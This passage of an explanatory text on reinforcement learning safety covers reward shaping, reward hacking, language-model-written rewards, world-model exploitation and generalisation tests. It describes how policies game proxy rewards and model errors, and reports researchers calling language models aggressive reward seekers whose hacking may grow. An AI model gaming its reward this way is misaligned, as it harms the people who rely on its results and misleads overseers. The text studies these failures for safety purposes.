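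The two potentials led to extra deaths because the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. In these experiments it was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent halfway along the straight line had a potential of −0.5, so stepping into the lava raised it to 0 and gave a bonus of about 0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. This advantage disappears over a whole episode, because every finished episode receives the same total bonus and only an agent that reaches the goal also receives the task reward. A policy at the start of training has not yet learned this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted the effect from the formula. They also tried lowering the potential next to the lava, but this did not help, and 56% of early episodes still ended in death. A drone trained outdoors with a straight-line potential might crash far more often than one trained without shaping.

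Another failure remains unexplained. On the harmless wall task with the smaller field of view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without shaping succeeded. In the stuck runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal. The researchers suspected a small bonus that the formula adds at every step far from the goal. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised, but two of ten runs still failed.

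All these results come from two tiny grids and one set of PPO settings. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was barely significant in the runs shown in the table (p = 0.0499), though it was clearer with the smaller field of view (p = 0.007).

Shaping can also change how a policy succeeds. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, trained an agent to fly through gaps in eight barriers in moderate wind. A score at each step measured how far the last action had moved the agent's vertical speed towards a recommended value. When PPO maximised the running total of these scores, the agent got through in 99% of episodes but cleared the edges of the gaps by only 0.053 on average, where half the height of a gap is 0.2. PPO with an ordinary reward for passing barriers cleared them by 0.112, and Yang's own method, which evaluates each action only by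 its immediate score, cleared them by 0.166. The recommended speed changes as the agent moves, so the scores do not cancel as differences in a potential would, which may partly explain the small clearance when PPO maximised their total. The study is small and has one author, but the three success rates were within about a point of each other, while the largest clearance was about three times the smallest.

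### When a proxy can mislead

The circling drone is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is what training maximises. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

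J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. In other words, a change of policy can improve the proxy and make the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that awards 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It ignores whether the kitchen is clean, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points and the proxy awards 1 for each, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning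 the kitchen alone (worth 3).

The robot in this example has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. The main theorem covers all the policies of a finite MDP, including those that choose actions at random. A proxy is unhackable over that set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

This is because expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. Slight changes to a policy can shift these counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the proxy and true rewards increase in the same direction, some shift raises one and lowers the other. For example, suppose the penalty for a collision should be 1,000 points but the designer sets it at 900, and both rewards give 1 point per metre of progress.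 A change that gains 9.5 m per flight and adds one collision per 100 flights raises the proxy by 0.5 points per flight and lowers the true reward by 0.5. A small error in the weights between objectives is therefore enough for a policy change to improve the proxy while reducing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and among policies that are almost deterministic. For a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, some useful unhackable proxy always exists besides the true reward, though the designer still has to find it. Potential-based shaping is safe even over all policies because it preserves their whole ranking.

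The theorem shows that a bad trade exists somewhere, but not whether training will find it or how much harm it would do. An error of 0.5 points per flight may not matter. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. For the drone, the base policy could be a human pilot, and the comparison would use measured collisions and deliveries, not the training reward. A policy can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, but that is a separate fault and needs different tests.

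Researchers saw reward hacking in experiments long before anyone defined it. Skalse and colleagues recall the boat that Clark and Amodei described in 2016, which spun in circles collecting power-ups in a racing game instead of following the track. They also report that Pan and colleagues, in 2022, wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some of these experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A test halfway through training would have missed the collapse, so engineers need to measure the true objective again on the final policy.

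### Rewards written by language models

Most designers find their rewards by trial and error, as did most of the driving teams that Knox and colleagues studied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues identified two dangers of this practice, overfitting and invalid task specifications. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh, cites that study as evidence that the process is laborious and error-prone even for experts. It examines methods in which a language model designs the reward, and introduces a benchmark, BIRD, to compare them.

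The methods share a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code, and writes candidate reward functions in Python. It does not see the reward that came with the simulator.
2. A program checks that each candidate runs and returns valid numbers. Some methods also test whether the candidate scores successful attempts above failed ones.
3. A standard algorithm such as PPO trains a policy on each candidate that passes.
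4. The method rates the trained policies. "Supervised" methods use a score or reward supplied by the benchmark. "Unsupervised" ones never see it, and may instead show video frames to a model that can interpret images.
5. The method keeps one or more of the best candidates, and the language model revises them in the next round.

Checking that a reward's code runs does not show what behaviour the reward will produce. In one round of the method Eureka, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed this check, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

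The researchers compared six published methods:

| Method | How it searches for a better reward | Sees the benchmark's score or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best candidate and revises it | Yes |
| RF-Agent | Explores a branching tree of earlier rewards | Yes |
| REvolve | Mutates and combines rewards in separate populations | Yes |
| R* | Swaps components between rewards and retunes their numbers | Yes |
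| CARD | Revises a single reward in each round | Yes |
| RDA | Splits the task into parts and rates each from video frames | No |

The comparison covered 21 simulated tasks in four suites. Meta-World has simple jobs for a robot arm, Gym MuJoCo has standard control problems such as hopping, Assistax has robots help a person with feeding or washing, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid walk and crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD, which trained four and ran on only two of the suites.

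REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. The other methods were hard to tell apart. Later rounds brought smaller improvements, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted their coefficients, much as human designers do.

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, across nine tasks and three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

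- rating the version of the policy that earned the most candidate reward during training, which is not always the last version
- giving the language model its feedback in summarised form
- ranking candidates by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the exchange in the prompt

Most of the rest made little or no clear difference, including many of the researchers' own ideas. But trying 24 simple variations on RDA led them to two new methods that ranked first and second overall. The gains in score seem real, since both methods also led on tasks that weren't used to develop them.

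The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the benchmark, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the average distance grew slightly over five rounds. Distance had almost no correlation with the resulting policy's score (−0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on Gym MuJoCo). Comparing a new reward formula with an expert's is therefore a poor substitute for watching the policy, at least for rewards of this kind.

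### High scores and what people saw

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two people rated 257 video clips of trained policies on whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Both raters were authors of the study. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose.

This is how their ratings of task completion compared with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

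| Suite | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The ratings and the score match poorly on the last two suites, for opposite reasons. On Assistax the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place, which the score did take into account. On HumanoidBench the raters were harsher than the score. The score rewards moving forward with the body upright, but the raters did not regard the result as walking or crawling.

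Nine of the 67 rated HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much. So the problem is in the reference reward itself, not just an odd result of training. An unnatural gait is not necessarily dangerous, however, and the two raters agreed less about naturalness than about task completion.

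A clearer danger appeared in an Assistax task in which a robot scratches a person's itch. One policy trained on a generated reward earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point its arm pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of over 3 kN. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg, and the researchers say it is enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a brief spike may lower the total only slightly. Anyone approving such a robot needs a record of the highest force in each episode, or, for the drone, the smallest clearance.

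Automated judges do not yet solve this problem. The researchers compared Claude Opus 5's ratings of the clips with the benchmark scores. On high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on the same 0-to-1 scale, nearly double its error on weaker ones, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23 on both. If that pattern holds beyond this small sample, the judge is least reliable on the policies that look ready for use. It also scored clips whose camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered this only when they looked at the clips themselves.

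The researchers expect better automation to make the problem worse. They describe language models as aggressive reward seekers and suggest that, as the search for rewards improves, scores will diverge further from what people intended unless the feedback also covers how the robot does its task. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not vary the model that wrote the rewards and so could not test whether a more capable one would produce more hacking or less.

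## Deciding whether to learn a model of the environment

The circling drone exploited a mistake in its reward. A policy trained on predicted flights can also exploit mistakes in the predictions, even when its reward is perfect. This is the main argument against using model-based reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems. The main argument for it is that a drone that practises on predicted flights needs fewer real ones, so it should crash less while it learns.

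### How small prediction errors add up

A learned model takes a state and an action and gives a probability for each possible next state. One measure of its error is the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the model's probability for any set of next states and the true probability. If δ is 0.01, the model's predicted chance of a collision in the next step could be 0% when the true chance is 1%.

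Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them correctly, and γ is 0.99. The highest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Let D be the largest gap, over all states, between a policy's true value and its value in the model. The Bellman equation splits this gap into two parts. The model puts up to 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, where the value can be wrong by up to 100 points, which costs at most 1 point. It may also misjudge the value of the next state by up to D. Both errors lie one step ahead, so γ discounts them:

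D ≤ γ · δ/(1 − γ) + γD = 0.99 + 0.99D

Solving for D gives the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002:

D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)² = 99

A 1% error per step could therefore account for 99 of the 100 available points. Errors in predicted rewards matter much less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. If every reward were wrong by 0.01, the value would change by at most 1 point.

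The lemma is too pessimistic, however, because it lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much of the probability is still in the right place. After t steps this is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which leads to

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

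or about 49.7 in this example. Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions. Imagine a drone that earns 1 point for every step it hovers, but has a 1% chance per step of a motor failure that ends its earnings for good. A model that leaves out the failure values hovering at 100, while its true value is about 50.

The bounds depend heavily on how far ahead the return looks. With δ = 0.01 they are:

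| γ | Highest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

These figures apply to a single policy run in both the model and the real environment. The policy that performs best in the model can fall short of the best policy for the real environment by up to twice as much, so at γ = 0.99 the bound guarantees almost nothing.

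These bounds describe the worst case, and a particular model may do far better. Total variation distance also ignores how far off a wrong prediction is. If the drone's next position is certain and the model predicts a point one millimetre away, δ is 1, the largest error possible. The bounds therefore show only that a small error per step is weak evidence that a model will be accurate over a long flight.

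### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10 plans the figure is 1.5, and with 10,000 it is 3.9, so a more thorough search makes the chosen plan's predicted score less reliable.

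The problem gets worse if the model is less accurate in some places than in others. Suppose 10 of the 100 plans cross a part of the forest where the drone has little data, and the standard deviation there is 5 points. The best-looking of those ten plans will be overrated by 7.7 points on average, and it will nearly always beat the other 90. The planner will then favour the part of the forest where the model is least accurate.

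*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports similar behaviour in a learning agent. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They trained the policy, which had only 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the second network's simulation of the game.

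In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also received the prediction network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the predicted game more or less random through a setting called temperature. They trained a policy at each of five settings and then tested it in the real game:

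| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the two policies with nearly perfect scores in the model. At the lowest temperature, the agent did not need a trick to score well, because the model always produced the most likely outcome and its monsters never fired. More randomness made the model's faults harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Only scores in the real game show which temperature is best, and finding it for a drone could mean flying a policy like the one that scored 193.

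The problem is not limited to crude models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, adapts the definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues. A model is exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. The researchers prove that, for a finite MDP and the set of all policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the set includes only policies within any fixed margin of the best one. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues guaranteed a useful unhackable proxy when the set of policies is finite, but the new study gives a counterexample to the corresponding guarantee for models.

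As with reward hacking, the theorem does not show how much harm results, and the researchers concede that small, rare errors in the ranking are unlikely to matter for safety. They therefore also work out how far ahead a planner can look if designers tolerate some error. Suppose nobody minds a wrong ranking unless the model prefers one policy, and reality the other, by more than ε points each. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

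H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. The drone's γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, at which the designers would have to tolerate errors of almost 50 points.

### Predicting well and controlling well

Engineers usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether better predictions lead to better control. They compared 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of the running "cheetah" robot. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data spread across all possible states had no clear relationship with reward.

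In a further experiment, an optimiser adjusted only the last layer of a good CartPole model, about 1% of the network's parameters, to minimise the controller's reward, with a large penalty for any loss of predictive accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the test data rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except at one moment. Because this was a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, but it does show that testing predictions alone cannot establish that a controller is safe.

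For the drone, the mismatch could easily come from the data. Most recorded steps would be uneventful flight through open air, so a model could predict almost all of them well and still be wrong about the half-second in which a gust pushes the drone towards a trunk. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to states near an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce. But this method requires knowing a good path in advance, and models trained too close to that path did worse because the controller strayed from it and the model could not predict what happened next.

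Later work treats the mismatch as unsolved. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the proposed remedies and still described how best to learn a model as an open question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable in one fixed task but becomes critical when the environment changes. Since Lobel and Parr's bound rules out a better general guarantee, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing what the model learns to do.

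### Ensembles, short predictions and penalties

One way to limit exploitation is to find out where the model lacks data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a method called PETS, which does this with an ensemble of networks:

1. It records real transitions and makes five datasets by drawing from the record at random, with repeats.
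2. It trains one network on each dataset. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it, which covers real randomness such as gusts. Where data are scarce, the five networks tend to disagree.
3. From the current state, it proposes many sequences of actions and simulates several copies of the robot through each one. The networks share the copies between them.
4. It picks the sequence with the highest average reward, carries out only the first action, measures the real state and plans again.

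PETS starts each plan from a fresh measurement, so old prediction errors do not carry over. On the cheetah task, it needed 8 times less data than SAC and 125 times less than PPO.

However, averaging over the copies does not make a planner cautious, because a high average can hide a crash predicted by one copy. A cautious planner would give more weight to the copy that predicts the worst outcome. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds on PETS for this kind of cautious planning. Disagreement between the networks is also only a rough warning, because five networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake. Chua and colleagues warn that the spread a network predicts is arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data.

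*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which keeps the model's predictions short. MBPO starts from a state the robot actually visited, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps, and trains the policy on the resulting data with SAC. If the model's per-step error δ is 0.01, the predicted and true state distributions overlap by at least 95% after 5 steps, but the guaranteed overlap falls below 1% after 500.

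On a simulated walking robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On the hopping robot, predicting a single step ahead kept much of the benefit, but predictions of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. The policy's return in the model closely followed its real return, so the policy did not appear to be exploiting the model's errors. The theoretical support was weaker, because the researchers' first bound, taken literally, favours predictions of zero steps, which means not using the model at all. They could justify using it only after measuring how its error grew as the policy changed.

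Those results did not carry over well to other tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO with the same settings on a different set of simulated control tasks, and on six of them it failed to improve the policy at all. MBPO without its predicted data is SAC, so the paper attributes the failure to the predicted data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the predictions accordingly.

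A third remedy changes the reward. *MOPO* (2020) trains a policy from recorded data alone and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

r̃ = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty of the prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 110 and a total uncertainty of 4, and another has a predicted return of 100 and a total uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 5 their scores are 90 and 97.5, so the agent chooses the less uncertain plan.

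MOPO's policy is guaranteed to do about as well as the best policy that keeps to states where the model is reliable, but only if u is at least as large as the true error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that in practice u comes from rules of thumb based on the ensemble. If all the networks make the same mistake, the penalty is close to zero where the policy needs it. The designer also has to choose λ, another exchange rate. A low value lets the policy exploit the model's errors, while a high one can stop it from improving on the behaviour in the data. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the data include the expert's own decisions.

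*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO and a model learned from recorded data, and applies the result to real robots. The series of algorithms that includes DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) relies on learned models even more heavily, training policies entirely inside them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that developers judge such models by prediction accuracy or task performance, and that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies wrongly.

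### What a learned model can offer

Needing fewer real trials can make training safer. If a robot fell once every 1,000 steps throughout training, it would fall 3,000 times in 3 million steps but only 300 times in 300,000. A method that learns from existing records needs no new falls before the first test. This matters most when training happens on real machines, and less for the delivery drone, which trained in a simulator where a crash does no damage.

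Engineers can also examine a learned model. *Clarifying RL*, a post by Lambert on the Interconnects blog, describes the ability to run diagnostics without live experiments as the main benefit of model-based methods, but adds that their peak performance is weaker. An engineer can use the drone's model to predict the effect of a hard left turn at 10 m/s and compare the prediction with a recorded flight. During operation, the drone can compare each prediction with its next measurement and slow down when they stop matching. The value function of a model-free policy gives only an expected total reward, which is much harder to check against a single event.

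Planning with a model also lets the operator set limits separately from the reward. The planner could reject every sequence of actions that would bring the drone within 0.25 m of an obstacle, however fast the route. To require 2 m near a school, the operator would change one number, without retraining. But the limit is only as reliable as the model's predictions. If the predicted position can be wrong by up to 0.3 m, the planner has to require 0.55 m to guarantee 0.25 m.

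With a known limit on the model's error, engineers can even prove that a controller is stable. Suppose a controller corrects the drone's height, and the learned model predicts that it reduces any height error x to 0.8x in one step. If that prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1 m, the true error after the step is at most

0.8|x| + 0.1

which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.5 m. A drone that starts within 3 m of its target height will therefore stay within 3 m, and its error will shrink towards 0.5 m or less.

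The proof requires the 0.1 m limit to hold for every height error up to 3 m, including untested ones, so engineers have to assume a limit on how quickly the prediction error changes with height. Suppose they test at 1 m intervals, never find a prediction error above 0.05 m, and can assume that it changes by at most 0.1 m per metre of height. Every height in the range is within half a metre of a test point, so the prediction error is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 m throughout. Engineers also need a starting controller that is safe enough to run the tests.

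Seven tests cover this one variable, but if the drone's state had 12 variables and each needed seven values, covering every combination would take about 14 billion tests. The assumption of smoothness can also fail. Chua and colleagues note that contact makes a robot's motion discontinuous, and that models which assume smoothness handle this poorly. A proof of this kind might therefore cover a drone in open air, but probably not one that has just hit a branch.

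Model-free methods share some of these problems. Q-learning takes the highest of several estimated values, so it overestimates for the same reason as the planner with 100 plans. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes Double DQN, which reduces this bias. PPO trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors. When a model-free policy learns in the real environment, experience eventually corrects overestimates, but for a drone that experience may include a crash.

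### When the objection holds

Engineers can avoid most of the risks described here when they already know the model, as in aircraft collision avoidance. The equations of flight, with the drone's measured mass and thrust, still apply in parts of the forest where it has never flown. A network trained on flight records has no such basis for predictions outside its data. Janner and colleagues note that an exact model is most useful for planning far ahead, whereas errors make a learned model's long predictions unreliable. Known models also have errors, such as a wrong figure for drag, but engineers can often identify the quantity in doubt and measure it.

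The claim that model-based reinforcement learning is unsuitable for safety-critical use is therefore too broad. It holds for a policy that depends on long predictions from a model learned from scratch and is judged mainly by its score in that model. Ha and Schmidhuber's results show that such a score can be worthless. The claim also holds when the data contain few examples of the danger, which is hard to avoid because a careful pilot's flight records, for instance, include hardly any collisions. An ensemble may give a warning in such cases, but not reliably.

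The claim is much weaker when the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans from real measurements, and when engineers have checked the model's error near the hazards. They still need to test the finished policy outside the model and have a way to stop unsafe actions that does not rely on the model's predictions. A model-free policy also needs these two safeguards.

The delivery drone would gain little from learning a complete model of flight, because its engineers already have a simulator. It would make more sense to learn only what the simulator leaves out, such as the gusts behind a row of trees, and to predict those effects a second or so ahead.

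## Measuring performance in environments the policy has not seen

A delivery drone may cross the same simulated forests many thousands of times during training, but the trees in a customer's forest will be in different places. The drone's score in the training forests can't show whether it has learned to avoid trees in general or only trees in the positions it trained on. As recently as 2019, researchers customarily tested policies in the same environments used for training.

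### Contexts and the generalisation gap

A contextual MDP describes a family of related tasks. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context c from a distribution p(c) and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context determines the transition probabilities, rewards and starting states, while the available actions are the same in every context. For the drone, c could include the positions of the trees, the average wind and the weight of the parcel.

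Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap of a policy π as

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

where J_train and J_test are the average returns over the two sets. Suppose a fast policy earns 140 in the training forests and 110 in new ones, while a slow policy earns 95 and 90. The slow policy has a gap of 5 and the fast one a gap of 30, but the fast one still does better in new forests. A policy that set the rotors at random might earn −40 in both, for a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at the return in unseen environments. The gap is useful for breaking ties, or when someone cares more about performance in use staying close to what they saw in training than about a high average.

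An environment can be new to a policy in two ways. If the simulator generates pine forests at random and engineers train the policy on 200 of them, the 201st is a fresh sample from the same distribution. A forest with power lines, or with winds stronger than the generator ever produced, lies outside that distribution. The policy's average performance over enough fresh samples is a fair estimate of how it will do on further samples, but very weak evidence of how it will handle power lines. Kirk and colleagues point out that the contextual MDP alone does not guarantee generalisation, since it is easy to construct families of tasks in which performance in some contexts does not predict performance in others. Engineers therefore have to assume, and justify, some similarity between the training environments and the real ones.

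High scores on fresh samples can also hide differences between policies. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes two agents trained with random starting positions and reward locations. Both succeeded almost every time on the test distribution, so an analyst could have concluded that both generalise. A difference appeared only when the analyst deliberately altered the environment.

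### What CoinRun measured

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a video game built to measure the gap between training and test performance. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can create as many levels as they like and keep the test levels separate from the training levels.

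Cobbe et al. (2019) trained nine PPO agents to play the video game CoinRun. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some overfitting remained even with 16,000 levels. The ninth agent, which met about 2 million levels, did best on the test levels.

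These numbers are large for such a simple game, and the drone's task is harder, but they come from one game and from networks that were small even then. A deeper network did better on unseen levels at every size of training set, so engineers cannot apply the figure of 4,000 to other tasks. Because the coin's position was fixed, these tests also could not distinguish an agent that sought the coin from one that ran right. Other researchers later tested this by moving the coin.

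Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried four standard remedies from supervised learning:

- a penalty on large network weights (L2 regularisation)
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- data augmentation, here covering random rectangles of the image with random colours
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network

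All four methods improved performance on unseen levels, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout helped only slightly more than using one, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Making the agent behave more randomly during training helped more than any of the four. Sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one worked about as well as giving PPO a larger bonus for spreading its probability over several actions. The runs with added randomness lasted 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others, because the agent learned more slowly.

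In a harder version of the game with many coins, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels themselves. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a larger set contains more easy levels where an agent can learn skills for the difficult ones.

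### Why the best policy for training can be the wrong one

Overfitting alone does not easily explain why random actions are such a good remedy. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation, arguing that a policy should behave differently on unfamiliar levels than on familiar ones, and that standard training does not encourage this.

A robot might have to leave a room with two doors, one of them locked. In each training level, it can learn which door opens from a detail such as the wallpaper pattern. In a new level, it doesn't recognise the wallpaper, and it can know at most that the exit is behind the left door in 60% of levels. It can try again after a wrong choice.

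| Behaviour in a new level | Levels it eventually escapes | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries the left door | 60% | No limit in the other 40% |
| Picks a door at random each time | 100% | 2 |
| Tries left 55% of the time | 100% | 1.98 |
| Tries left, then right if left is locked | 100% | 1.4 |

The first three policies are memoryless, so their past failures do not affect their choices. The best memoryless policy chooses the more likely option 55% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in problems of this kind, the probability of each choice should be proportional to the square root of the chance that it is correct. Here the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4 are in the ratio 55 to 45.

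All four behaviours can look identical in the training levels, because a robot that recognises the wallpaper opens the correct door on its first attempt. It therefore has no reason to learn what to do after a mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues tested generalisation with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item in a picture, lost a point for each wrong guess, and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right. Deep Q-learning produced an agent that repeated a wrong first answer forever. Two variants matched this agent's performance in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

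The general argument uses a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Let D be all the evidence from the training environments, and let P(M | D) be the probability that the true environment is M given D. In what Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP, an environment M is drawn from P(M | D) at the start of each episode, and the agent has to act without knowing which environment was drawn. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the test environment.

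An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, and standard algorithms look for one. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best memoryless policy may have to be random. This difficulty doesn't arise for a classifier in supervised learning, which guesses once per picture and does best by choosing the most likely label. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same kind of randomness everywhere can fail badly. A good policy would act decisively in familiar mazes and explore only in unfamiliar ones.

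In a safety-critical version of the door example, the wrong door destroys the robot. Always choosing left then succeeds in 60% of new levels and choosing at random in 50%, while remembering a failed try is useless. Looking before choosing does help. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map, which works every time in the training zoos once it has learned their maps, or it can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot learns to use the map in training, but if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been better.

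Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unknown environment can take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent might be in. For example, a drone needs to pause and scan each gap between trees in a new forest. In its training forests, it already knows which gaps are clear, so pausing would lose time and training would tend to remove the pause.

Their remedy, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. They tested LEEP on four games from ProcGen, a 2020 suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. With 200 training levels, it clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on unseen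 levels fell during training and ended below that of the initial random policy.

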